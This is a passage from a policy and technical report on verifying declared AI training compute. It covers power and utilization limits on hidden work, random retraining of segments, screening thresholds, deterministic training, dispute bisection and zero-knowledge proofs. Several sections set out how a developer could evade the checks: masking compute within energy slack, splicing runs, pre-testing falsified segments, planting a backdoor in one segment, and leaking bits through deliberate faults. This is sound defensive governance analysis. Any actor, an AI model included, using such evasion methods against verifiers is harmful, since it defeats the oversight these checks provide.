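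The smallest violation that the verifier can see depends on how precisely it knows the utilization:

smallest visible violation ≈ operations at full speed × uncertainty in utilization

In the example, each percentage point of utilization equals 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or nearly 3 percent of the declared total. A verifier who can only narrow utilization to a ten-point range could miss 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Better electricity meters would not help, because the number of chip-hours is already certain.

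The range is hard to narrow. Baker and colleagues report that utilization varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the type of work, hardware and software, although around 50 percent is common for large training runs. To narrow it, the verifier can look at similar jobs on similar clusters or model the work in detail. The verifier could also retrain a segment and time it, but a developer might submit deliberately slow code.

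Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilization high so that a developer can't hide work by claiming to be less efficient than it is. An honest developer with mediocre software would then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. They suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed level, possibly for a fee, since greater efficiency would lower the developers' costs.

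### Useful operations and repeated ones

The second method in the table, estimating operations from sensors, has a different problem, which is that chips often do the same calculation twice. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and recomputing them can be faster than storing and retrieving them. Hardware operations include these repeated calculations, which model operations leave out.

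If the software repeats the entire forward pass, it does four units of work for every three useful ones: one forward, two backward and one repeated. The 1.3 × 10²⁵ useful operations in the example would then require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ hardware operations. A verifier that does not allow for repeats would be unable to explain a quarter of the measured operations. If the verifier allows for a full repeat but the developer stored the results instead, up to 4.3 × 10²⁴ hidden operations could go undetected.

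The agreement could forbid repeated operations, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally has no repeated operations.

The verifier must also infer the number of operations from the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a developer could hide from a perfect power meter. On an Nvidia A100 chip, an operation of the declared type cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A developer can therefore do the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

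hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + idle slack] ÷ 0.51

Here 0.51 picojoules is the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation, and the idle slack is the uncertainty about the energy a chip uses when it is not computing. Even without the idle slack, each declared operation can mask about two hidden ones, if the chip has time to do them.

Hidden work could amount to at most 116 percent of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a less precise format that runs twice as fast. Any single schedule may fall short of this limit. In a test, the researchers hid 41 percent without using more energy than an honest run.

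The limit on hidden work falls to 34 percent if the verifier repeats the declared work, measures the energy it uses and knows the chip's clock speed. No method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, and without it the limit stays near 100 percent. If the verifier meets all three conditions, the limit falls further, to 5.9 percent, when the hidden work resembles one of two tested language-model calculations and the chip never cools enough to reach its lowest idle power. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and do not extend the result to a facility. If 5.9 percent did apply to the 10,000 chips in the example, about 2 × 10²⁴ hidden operations would still be possible.

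### Who has to trust the sensors

The chip counters in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments are easy to collect but also easy to forge, because the readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls. The reported accuracy depends on nobody tampering with them. Guarding against tampering would require a protected way to read the counters, a hardware key on the chip to sign the readings, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. A cloud company checking its customers can trust the readings more, since it controls the machines.

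External sensors don't rely on the developer's software, but the developer still controls the building and could run a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident seals, cameras, inspections and a rough comparison of the metered power with the heat the facility gives off. The developer also needs protection, because a sensor could contain a spying device. The developer could examine a random sample of the sensors, and inspectors could read the logs on site under supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

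Even perfect sensors cover only the chips they are attached to. MIRI's overview describes Robi Rahman's simulations of training spread over many small clusters, each below the size that regulators would monitor. He found that less than $4 billion of hardware arranged this way could exceed 10²⁶ operations. A verifier would need other means, such as chip tracking and whistleblower programs, to learn that such clusters exist.

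## How much to retrain: thresholds, random draws and cost

After screening a run, the verifier has to decide how many segments to retrain. Retraining too few may let a false transcript through, but each extra segment reduces the savings from screening. The plan in the literature is to retrain every segment the screen flags, plus some the verifier picks at random.

### What random retraining can catch

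Suppose a share s of the segments is false and the verifier retrains k segments picked at random. The first draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − s. Each miss leaves fewer true segments to draw from, so later draws are slightly less likely to miss. The developer escapes only if every draw misses, and therefore

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

To have a 95 percent chance of catching a run in which a tenth of the segments are false, the verifier needs 0.9^k to be at most 0.05:

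k ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The checker must therefore retrain 29 segments, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate for SciCheck. In a very long run, it would need to retrain 59 randomly drawn segments if 5 percent of all segments were false, and 299 if 1 percent were.

The formula does not include the length of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning and inference on proprietary models, gives the example of 1,000 blocks of computation, 100 of them false. Ten random checks catch the cheat about 65 percent of the time. Ten random checks of 200 segments with 20 false ones do about as well, but they require repeating 5 percent of the run instead of 1 percent. A verifier can therefore save computing by requiring shorter segments, as long as the developer can store the extra checkpoints. But a developer who needs to falsify only one segment then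 has more places to hide it.

Shavit's estimate of how many chips to inspect uses the same formula, where s is the share of the world's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip has stored a hash of the weights. He assumes a world total of ten million chips, of which a run of 10²⁵ operations completed in 30 days would occupy only about 1,300. Of those, 95 percent would hold a hash, so s is about 0.012 percent and the verifier needs some 19,000 inspections every 30 days. Random sampling therefore works badly against anything rare, though it works well against widespread falsification.

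### SciCheck's pass rates

Nguyen and colleagues tested the bound on fabricated runs, in which the developer stopped training early and invented the rest of the record. For each skipped segment, the developer submitted the same checkpoint as the start and the end. Retraining moves the weights away from that checkpoint, which gives an error of 1 on their scale. The highest tolerance they used was 0.84, so the check caught the run whenever the draw included a wholly fabricated segment.

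| Share of the run fabricated | Highest pass rate the formula allows with 10 draws | Measured pass rate across three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from the cat-and-dog classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, all ten draws missed the fabricated part. The expected rate of such misses was about 30 percent of runs, but the actual rate was 47 percent. If the runs were independent, a miss rate this high would occur in about one in 70 groups of 45. The experiment had nine such groups, so the result is unusual but not alarming.

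The other run that passed shows a weakness in the formula. One draw did land on the segment in which training had stopped, but 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine. The error was 0.58, below that network's tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was loose because the chips did not reproduce the network's calculations exactly, even for honestly trained segments.

The formula holds only if retraining a false segment always exposes it. If retraining exposes only a fraction r of the false segments checked, the verifier has to replace s with r × s. At r = 0.5, the verifier needs 59 draws instead of 29.

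### Keeping the draws hidden

The developer must commit to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will retrain. SciCheck's current design breaks this rule. The developer commits to one epoch of checkpoints at a time, learns which segments the verifier has drawn from that epoch, and deletes the checkpoints for the other segments. This cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but a developer who knows there will be ten draws can tell after the tenth that nobody will check the rest of the run.

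With ten random draws from 200 segments, the last drawn segment is on average about number 183. If the developer learned whether each segment had been drawn as soon as it committed to that segment, it could fabricate the remaining 17 or so without risk. The SciCheck experiments do not measure this danger, because the simulated forgers did not react to the draws.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to retrain it. At 5 percent per segment, the verifier would still retrain ten on average, and earlier draws would not help anyone predict later ones. The chance of catching at least one of 20 false segments would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, only slightly lower than if the verifier retrained exactly ten. The verifier's workload would be less predictable, usually between 4 and 16 segments.

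### A worked example

Consider a run of 200 segments and a screen that costs 1.3 percent of the training compute, the figure for the tests on checkpoints. Assume that the screen flags 2 percent of honest segments and that the verifier adds ten random ones. The 2 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has published a false-flag rate for those tests. In an honest run the screen flags four segments on average, so the verifier retrains about 14:

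cost = 1.3% + (4 + 10) ÷ 200 = 8.3% of the training compute

Each percentage point added to the false-flag rate raises the cost by one percentage point. The cost also varies from run to run. About one honest run in 50 gets nine or more flags, which brings its cost to at least 10.8 percent.

The chance that an honest run gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If verifiers treated a flag as an accusation, they would accuse almost every honest developer, so they can use flags only to guide the retraining.

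Now suppose that 20 of the segments are false and the screen flags each of them with probability 0.3. The screen misses all 20 with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, and the ten random draws miss them with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Both fail together about three times in 10,000, so the verifier detects the cheat more than 99.9 percent of the time. A screen that overlooks most false segments is good enough here, because the cheat can go undetected only if the screen misses all 20.

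The result is much worse if the developer has learned to pass the screen, so that it flags false segments no more often than honest ones:

chance of escape ≈ 0.98^20 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.67 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23

The chance of detection falls to about 77 percent. If the developer needs only one false segment, the verifier finds it about 7 percent of the time, because it retrains only 14 of the 200 segments.

The verifier could also drop the screen and spend nearly the same computing on 16 random draws. The table compares the two plans.

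| False segments | Chance that the screen flags each one | Detection with the screen and 10 draws | Detection with 16 draws and no screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 20 | 2% | 77% | 81% |
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 8% |
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 8% |

Once the developer has learned to pass the screen, using it is slightly worse than having no screen, because its flags are then no more useful than a few extra random draws and cost more. But the verifier loses only a few percentage points then, and gains far more when the screen works. To get back to 95 percent detection against 20 false segments that pass the screen, the verifier would need 25 random draws, for a total cost of about 15.8 percent.

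A developer can hide a great deal of training by falsifying a single segment. A spliced record presents parts of two runs as one, so only the segment at the join has to be false, and the developer never declares the second run's earlier training. Baker and colleagues therefore regard low-compute tests on every segment as the more viable defence against splicing. These tests probably have much better than a 30 percent chance of catching a splice, since the splice in the GPT-2 experiment produced a sharp jump in the weights. A developer who smooths the jump with interpolated checkpoints has to falsify more segments, so a random draw is more likely to pick one.

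### Where to set the threshold

The verifier can make the screen more or less sensitive. The best setting depends on how far apart the test scores of honest and false segments lie. Suppose that the scores of honest segments follow a bell curve and those of false segments follow the same curve, shifted upwards. The 2 and 30 percent in the example then correspond to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. If the verifier moves the cut-off and still draws ten random segments, it gets these results:

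| Honest segments flagged | False segments flagged | Cost for an honest run | Detection, 20 false segments | Detection, 1 false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 6.8% | 98.6% | 19% |
| 2% | 30% | 8.3% | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 5% | 45% | 11.3% | Over 99.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 60% | 16.3% | Over 99.9% | 62% |

A strict cut-off makes better use of compute when falsification is widespread, but a more sensitive screen is worth the extra compute when only one segment is false. In that case, raising the false-flag rate from 2 to 5 percent uses another 3 percent of the training compute and raises detection by about 14 percentage points, while using the same compute for six more random draws would add only about two. The more sensitive screen loses this advantage if the developer has learned to pass it, so the verifier needs some random draws at any cut-off.

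The verifier can also concentrate its draws on the parts of the run that worry it most, an approach that *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests for auditors. For example, a developer may use its most specialised data in the last 50 segments. If the verifier took all ten draws from those segments, it would have at least a 20 percent chance of catching a single false one. Only the screen could catch a false segment elsewhere, so a developer who guessed the plan would cheat earlier in the run.

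### When the false-flag rate is wrong

All these calculations depend on a false-flag rate that the verifier has to estimate from honest training, and the SciCheck experiments show how easily that estimate can go wrong. For the version that uses only logged statistics, Nguyen and colleagues used verifiers trained with two random seeds to choose cut-offs that rejected fewer than 5 percent of honest runs. When they tried the same cut-offs with a third seed, which meant a new reference run, the share of honest runs rejected rose to 5.2 percent for the physics classifier, 6.7 percent for the cat-and-dog classifier and 9.6 percent for the digit network.

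Most of the excess came from one verifier per network, whose single reference run was atypical. The developers' honest runs were no worse than before. The researchers propose calibrating on several reference runs, which should help, but each one takes as much compute as a full training run.

The estimate for individual steps was also too low. In honest submissions, 2 to 4 percent of steps exceeded the cut-off instead of the intended 1 percent. If the false-flag rate in the worked example doubled, the screen would flag eight honest segments instead of four, and the cost would rise from 8.3 to 10.3 percent.

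To estimate a 2 percent rate to within one percentage point, a verifier needs about 750 honest segments, or nearly four runs of 200 segments each, and more if segments from the same run tend to behave alike. Few developers train that many frontier models under comparable settings. The random draws can supply some of the data, because each one that passes retraining is another confirmed honest segment. Choi and colleagues want random draws partly to establish how far the weights normally move.

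### What the figures assume

The worked example assumes that honest segments are flagged independently of each other. But a change in the learning rate could cause several neighbouring segments to be flagged at once. If honest flags always came in blocks of four, the verifier would still retrain an average of four flagged segments per honest run, but only about 64 percent of honest runs would have any flags. Those runs would have more flags and need more retraining to check.

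For false segments, the assumption matters more. The 99.9 percent figure requires the screen to have 20 separate chances to detect the cheat, but a method that fools the screen once may well fool it every time. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the screen can detect the developer's method at all, and that otherwise it flags false segments at the same rate as honest ones. Detection then falls to about 84 percent, even though the screen still flags about 30 percent of false segments on average.

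Simulations of power monitoring by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that such dependence is realistic. With the strongest disguise, which hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, 13 percent of runs went undetected for a whole day. Almost none would have if each of the day's 288 observations had given an independent chance of detection. Some of the gap is due to a stricter threshold, which allowed a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of honest runs, but the disguise probably also worked better throughout the day on some runs than on others.

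The example also assumes that retraining exposes every false segment and clears every honest one. That is optimistic, because in the earlier experiments by Su and colleagues, retraining long segments did not expose small manipulations.

### Developers who know the tests

A developer who knows the threshold for how far the weights may move can run that check in private before committing to the record, because the same checkpoints always give the same result. If the check flags 30 percent of false segments and the developer can remake a segment until it passes, each segment takes only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average. Memorization tests are harder to prepare for because the verifier chooses the sample of documents after the developer commits, so the developer can only estimate its chances of passing.

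The SciCheck experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because Nguyen and colleagues tested one way of fabricating a run and did not test forgers who design records to pass retraining. For any test whose details are public, the 77 percent in the worked example is therefore a better planning figure than the 99.9 percent.

The verifier can respond by keeping one test secret, as Shavit recommends. Even a weak secret test helps against widespread falsification. If the developer has learned to pass the known screen but a secret test flags each of the 20 false segments with probability 0.1, the chance of detection rises from 77 to about 97 percent. However, the secret test will also produce false flags, and the developer may work out what it measures once the verifier acts on its results.

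The verifier can also choose tests that take a lot of extra computing to evade. Kimpson and colleagues found that a developer could defeat simpler power tests, which look for a rhythm at one fixed frequency, by varying the amount of work in each training step. This hid 88 percent of observations without slowing the chips. To evade their tracking method, the developer had to vary the work so much that training became far less efficient. This may be enough for a regulator, since a developer that has to double its computing to stay hidden has less reason to try.

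### How much detection is enough

For a developer that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, the verifier does not need certainty. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a false transcript is worth $100 million to the developer, which keeps that gain even if caught. A penalty of about $130 million is enough to deter it at a detection rate of 77 percent, and about $105 million is enough at 95 percent. Raising the rate from 77 to 95 percent by random draws nearly doubles the compute needed for checking, from 8.3 to 15.8 percent of the training compute. For a $1 billion training run, that adds $75 million to the cost of each check. A higher fine would deter the developer equally well and cost much less, if the law allows it and the developer can pay.

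If only one segment is false, the chance of detection is 7 percent, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.4 billion to deter cheating, which may not be credible. A developer that falsifies one segment in each of ten runs has about a 52 percent chance of being caught at least once, but later detection doesn't help if the first run already produced the forbidden model.

The developer decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, so it may cheat even when the true chance is high if it wrongly believes it has learned to pass every test. Verifiers that keep their tests secret therefore have a reason to publicise how well the whole system performs, for instance by reporting how many planted false records it caught.

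### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice between measuring many items roughly and a few precisely. The IAEA (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines three kinds of discrepancy in its *Safeguards Glossary*. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect only a small fraction is missing. The basic formula for the number of items to check is

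n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of defective items that would yield the amount of material the inspectors are worried about. For 200 items, 20 defects and β = 0.05, it gives 28. This is one fewer than the 29 draws above, because the formula allows for the fact that inspectors never pick the same item twice.

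The number of defects depends on how the diverter spreads the theft. Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of two full items' worth of material.

| Amount taken from each altered item | Items altered | Items to measure | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 | 156 | Low |
| One fifth | 10 | 52 | Medium |
| One fiftieth | 100 | 6 | High |

A diverter who alters only a few items has to take enough from each to make the loss obvious. Inspectors can therefore measure most items quickly and coarsely, and only a handful precisely. When measurement error is too large to ignore, the IAEA divides the sample among methods suited to the three kinds of defect. It also investigates further when the declared and measured amounts differ significantly, since the difference may indicate diversion. This is similar to retraining a segment of a training run after a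 check flags it.

The IAEA can calibrate its checks better than a verifier of AI training, which has no comparable archive of past inspections. The agency estimates measurement errors separately for each facility, type of material and method, often using paired readings by plant operators and inspectors from many inspections. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and several American institutions, describes a way to test the agency's assumptions. It simulates inspections with realistic measurement errors and numbers of each type of measurement to estimate the detection probability inspectors actually achieve. A verifier of AI training could do the same with simulated false transcripts.

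The comparison holds fairly well for large amounts of undeclared training. Suppose a developer wants to hide extra training equal to two segments. If it doubles the training in two segments, the weights will probably move conspicuously far. If it adds 2 percent to each of 100 segments, the screen may flag none of them, but ten random draws will almost certainly include an altered segment. The verifier then needs retraining precise enough to detect a 2 percent addition. In the GPT-2 experiments by Choi and colleagues, retraining detected a 5 percent addition, more than twice as large.

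The comparison with plutonium theft fails for other violations. A thief who needs a fixed quantity of plutonium has to take a lot from a few items or a little from many, but a developer who wants to plant a backdoor may need to change only one segment slightly. That change can be too small for the screen to detect, and random retraining will probably never include that segment.

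## What to do when a test flags part of a run

After a test flags a segment, the verifier starts with the least demanding check that could explain the flag and moves to a more demanding one only if doubt remains. The table lists the checks for a run of 200 equal segments.

| Check | Computing, as a share of the run | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Test ten times as many documents | About 0.07% | Whether an unlucky sample caused the flag |
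| Retrain the segment | 0.5% | Whether the declared data and settings lead close to the declared weights |
| Retrain it three more times | 1.5% | Whether the remaining difference is larger than hardware noise |
| Have the developer repeat it with closer checkpoints, and test those | 0.5% for the developer, less for the verifier | Where in the segment the record goes wrong |
| Retrain the other segments | Up to 99.5% | How much of the record is false |

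A larger sample helps only if the flag came from a test on sampled documents. If the flag came from a jump in the weights, the verifier can check whether the transcript declares a change that would explain the jump, such as a new learning rate, and then go straight to retraining.

If retraining leaves doubt, the verifier can ask the developer to repeat the segment too, which takes little computing but depends on the developer's cooperation. For a segment of 1,000 steps, the developer starts from the committed checkpoint, repeats the training and saves a new checkpoint every 50 steps, and the verifier tests the 20 short pieces. The last new checkpoint must also fall within the tolerance of the declared end of the segment. If a developer that used undeclared data repeats the segment with only the declared data, its last checkpoint will fall outside the tolerance. If it forces the weights to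 the declared end instead, at least one piece must be false. The verifier can retrain a suspicious piece, which accumulates much less noise than retraining the whole segment. Choi and colleagues proposed this procedure but did not test it.

Once the verifier confirms that one segment is false, it has less reason to trust the segments that passed the screen. It can retrain a larger random sample of them and, if that turns up more false segments, all the rest. Retraining every segment takes as much computing as retraining the full run, but the segments accumulate less noise and can run in parallel.

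### Why two honest runs differ

Chips store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

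A chip for AI training splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of chip divide the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Test accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 percent across the three types. They could repeat a run exactly on chips of the same type.

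A verifier can therefore either tolerate small differences or require training software that eliminates them.

### Setting the tolerance

To set a tolerance, the verifier needs to know how much honest repetitions vary. Nguyen and colleagues had the verifier retrain segments of its own reference run, then multiply the largest error by ten to get the tolerance. For the cat-and-dog classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run.

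At a tolerance of 0.84, a segment would pass even if the developer declared weights that had moved only a fifth of the way from the starting checkpoint to the correct end point. Four fifths of the movement would be missing, so the error would be 0.8. A partly fabricated segment passed in much the same way in the SciCheck experiments. Conversely, if the verifier's reference run happens to have unusually little noise, honest segments will exceed the tolerance.

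The verifier can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring the noise on the flagged segment itself. If four repetitions differ from each other by at most 0.01 but all differ from the declared weights by about 0.06, ordinary variation on the verifier's chips is unlikely to explain the difference. The developer's chips might still explain it if they are a different type, in which case the verifier should repeat the segment on that type before treating the difference as evidence.

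### Making training exactly repeatable

If an honest repetition gives identical weights, the verifier can compare hashes without a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across the three chip types by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding the output of each layer to 32 bits. Rounding removes most differences between chips, but occasionally two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounding to whole numbers. The developer records which way it rounded when a result was close to a boundary, and the verifier copies that choice.

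The verifier needed at most about 25 such corrections per step, but the developer could not predict which ones it would need and had to keep a large log. For GPT-2, with 117 million weights, the compressed log was about 20 megabytes for a step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, Choi and colleagues' 8.8-billion-token GPT-2 run would have produced roughly 340 terabytes of logs.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library, RepOps, that needs no log. It makes every chip do additions in the same order, which prevents some of the usual parallel work. Fixing the order for only one type of chip adds less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports doing this on a server with eight H100s.

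| Measurements by | Model and hardware | Added training time | Exact match between chip types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Models with 23 and 117 million weights on three types of Nvidia chip | 20–40% for the developer, 30–70% for the verifier | Yes |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama model with 1 billion weights on one A100 | 67% | Yes, by design |
| Arun and colleagues | The same model on one T4, a smaller chip | 374% | Yes, by design |
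| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% | Not tested |

The figures for RepOps understate its overhead for many developers because they compare it with ordinary training in 32-bit numbers. RepOps supports only that format so far, but developers often train in 16-bit formats to save memory and computation. It also works only on a single chip per run.

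The H100 figures are more relevant to large developers. The overhead rose from 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent for 8,192, mainly because of the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. The test did not include tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the arithmetic of each layer and exchange their results. The available deterministic settings for that exchange reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the faster of these settings could make each step 6 to 10 percent longer, though they expect much of the delay to overlap with other work. They propose new software to avoid the delay.

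Requiring deterministic training for every system would be a heavy burden. It adds overhead at every step, because developers can't make a segment exactly repeatable after it has been flagged. Even a 1.6 percent overhead is more than the 1.3 percent that Choi and colleagues calculated for screening a whole run, and it would be far higher for developers with mixed or older hardware. The requirement is easier to justify for a few very large runs on uniform chips. For other runs, the money is probably better spent on shorter segments and a carefully measured tolerance.

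### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When the developer and the verifier get different weights, exact repetition lets them find the step where their calculations diverged. Srivastava and colleagues use an "optimistic" method, in which everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the training, and each side puts hashes of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they search for the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the section of the run they are searching.

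Suppose a run has 16,000 steps and both sides can supply a hash of the weights after any step. They agree on the starting weights but not the final ones.

1. They compare hashes after step 8,000. The hashes match, so the disagreement began later.
2. They compare hashes after step 12,000. These differ, so it began between steps 8,000 and 12,000.
3. They compare hashes after step 10,000, and continue halving the remaining stretch.

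The remaining stretch always starts with matching hashes and ends with different ones. Since

16,000 ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.98

Fourteen comparisons isolate a single step. A judge with very little computing power can then repeat that step to decide who is right, and penalise either the developer for false training or the auditor for a false alarm. A developer that doesn't supply a requested hash in time fails the audit.

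The search saves the judge a lot of work, but the auditor still must repeat the entire run to get its own hashes. A verifier of AI training can avoid repeating the whole run by limiting the search to a flagged segment. The developer and the verifier both start from the committed checkpoint, and ten halvings are enough for a segment of 1,000 steps. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a similar arrangement, in which a verifier repeats one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints.

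This kind of search works only if the run can be repeated exactly. Otherwise, hardware noise would usually change the hash after the first step, and the search would end there whether or not the developer had cheated.

Gensyn, a company that builds networks for sharing computing, developed Verde to settle disputes between providers that run the same job. Verde replaces the repeated halving with fewer, larger rounds because hashing a large model takes time. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of a Llama model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. The two sides save a limited number of checkpoints, find the interval where their hashes first differ, and rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints.

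With 20 intervals per round, the disputed stretch shrinks from 16,000 steps to 800, then 40, 2, and finally 1. Each side repeats 842 steps, or about 5.3 percent of the run. With 100 intervals per round, the repeated work falls to about 1 percent, but storage for the 8-billion-weight model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

Verde then searches within the disputed step. A training step consists of many smaller operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and both sides hash the inputs and outputs of each one. The referee finds the first operation where they differ. If they disagree about what the operation should be, the referee checks the agreed model design. If they disagree about an input, a short Merkle proof shows which value is correct. The referee needs to calculate something only if they agree on the operation and its inputs but get different outputs. Arun and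 colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Verde guarantees a correct verdict if at least one side is honest. This also protects a developer from a dishonest verifier, since a false accusation goes through the same comparison. The published tests measure the overhead of RepOps on small and medium-sized models. Gensyn already uses Verde in a product called Judge, but only to check model evaluations, a much smaller task than training.

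### Zero-knowledge proofs in place of retraining

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a verifier that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. It could replace segment retraining when the developer won't let anyone else handle its weights or data. Existing proofs take far too long to generate for a large run. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing with their own method.

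In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design that they believe could work for frontier models within about 36 months.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and an exact description of a training step.
2. During training, the software hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
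3. Once these hashes are fixed, the verifier chooses a step and a random sample of the numbers in it.
4. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the sampled numbers follow from the committed inputs.
5. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights, the data or the model's structure.

The sampling uses the same logic as random draws of segments. If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a set are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with probability

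0.99^4,605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The taps matter because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a Llama model with 405 billion weights. Most of this increase comes from making training deterministic, and they measured that overhead only on the much smaller model. They assume hashing will add 0.5 to 1.5 percent once they have optimized the software. A less optimized version adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent, which would push the total above 11 percent for the longest sequences they tested.

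A proof would also cost more than repeating the step. Proving every layer of one step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 chips, or about $14,000. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, the step itself costs about $1,000. At these prices, proving a 500-step segment would cost $7 million, compared with $500,000 for retraining it. The design therefore relies on proving a few full steps and many small parts of others, for about $326,000 in total.

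Nobody has built the system. The paper lists 13 open problems, and the riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in the number formats that chips use. If that is impossible, the design will have to change. The current version also excludes models that send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, training spread over several data centers, and traffic between chips in the same server. Retraining is therefore the only one of the two methods that a verifier can use now to act on a flag.

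### Retraining without exposing secrets

Shavit's trusted cluster would protect the developer's secrets during retraining, but it requires chips that both sides trust. Cankaya considers this almost impossible for rival states. He points out that researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build such electronics and failed with anything beyond very simple chips.

He proposes an isolated evaluation room inside the developer's facility, where each side supplies its own computers. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link. The developer supplies the matching data, and each side's computers check the hashes, repeat the calculation and produce a verdict. Nothing leaves the room until the verdicts agree. If there is no problem, the released result contains only the hashes the verifier asked about.

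The developer also has to prevent the verifier's computers from hiding secrets in the timing or brightness of their signals, so the developer's equipment receives each outgoing message and resends it as a new signal. An optical splitter returns a copy to the verifier's computers, which check that the developer has not changed the message. Both sides only have to inspect simple parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no software.

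Cankaya illustrates the procedure with a request to a finished model, which takes much less computation than a training segment. If a run uses 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, each of its 200 segments takes 50,000 chip-hours. A room with 1,000 chips for each side would need about 50 hours to repeat one segment. Narrowing the dispute first would reduce that work, but the developer would have to repeat the segment on its own chips to produce more closely spaced checkpoints.

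Even a blocked result can leak information. A malicious computer in the room could give a wrong verdict when a secret digit is 1 and a correct one when it is 0. The two sides would see whether the verdicts agreed, so each deliberate fault could leak one bit. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a maximum fault rate and investigate if faults exceed it.

### Telling a fault from a violation

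Retraining can show that a record is false, but not why. Chips sometimes make unreported errors, such as flipping a single bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours at large companies. At the lower rate, they expect around 120 errors in a run the size of Llama's 405-billion-weight model.

If those 120 errors fell at random among 200 segments and each changed the weights, about 45 percent of the segments would contain at least one:

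1 − e^(−120 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.45

Any segment with a hardware error would fail an exact comparison, even if the developer had been honest. If the error rate were ten times higher, almost every segment would fail. A verifier that requires exact repetition therefore also needs a way to deal with hardware faults.

Narrowing the dispute gives the verifier some evidence about whether the error was accidental or deliberate. A single wrong number in one operation is consistent with a hardware fault, particularly if later steps follow correctly from the faulty result. A different batch of data, or unexplained differences over hundreds of consecutive steps, is much harder to explain as a random bit flip. The verifier can also compare the location and timing of errors with known problems such as failing memory or overheating. But a capable developer could spread small deliberate changes through the run so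 that they look like ordinary faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list designing tests for this as an open problem.

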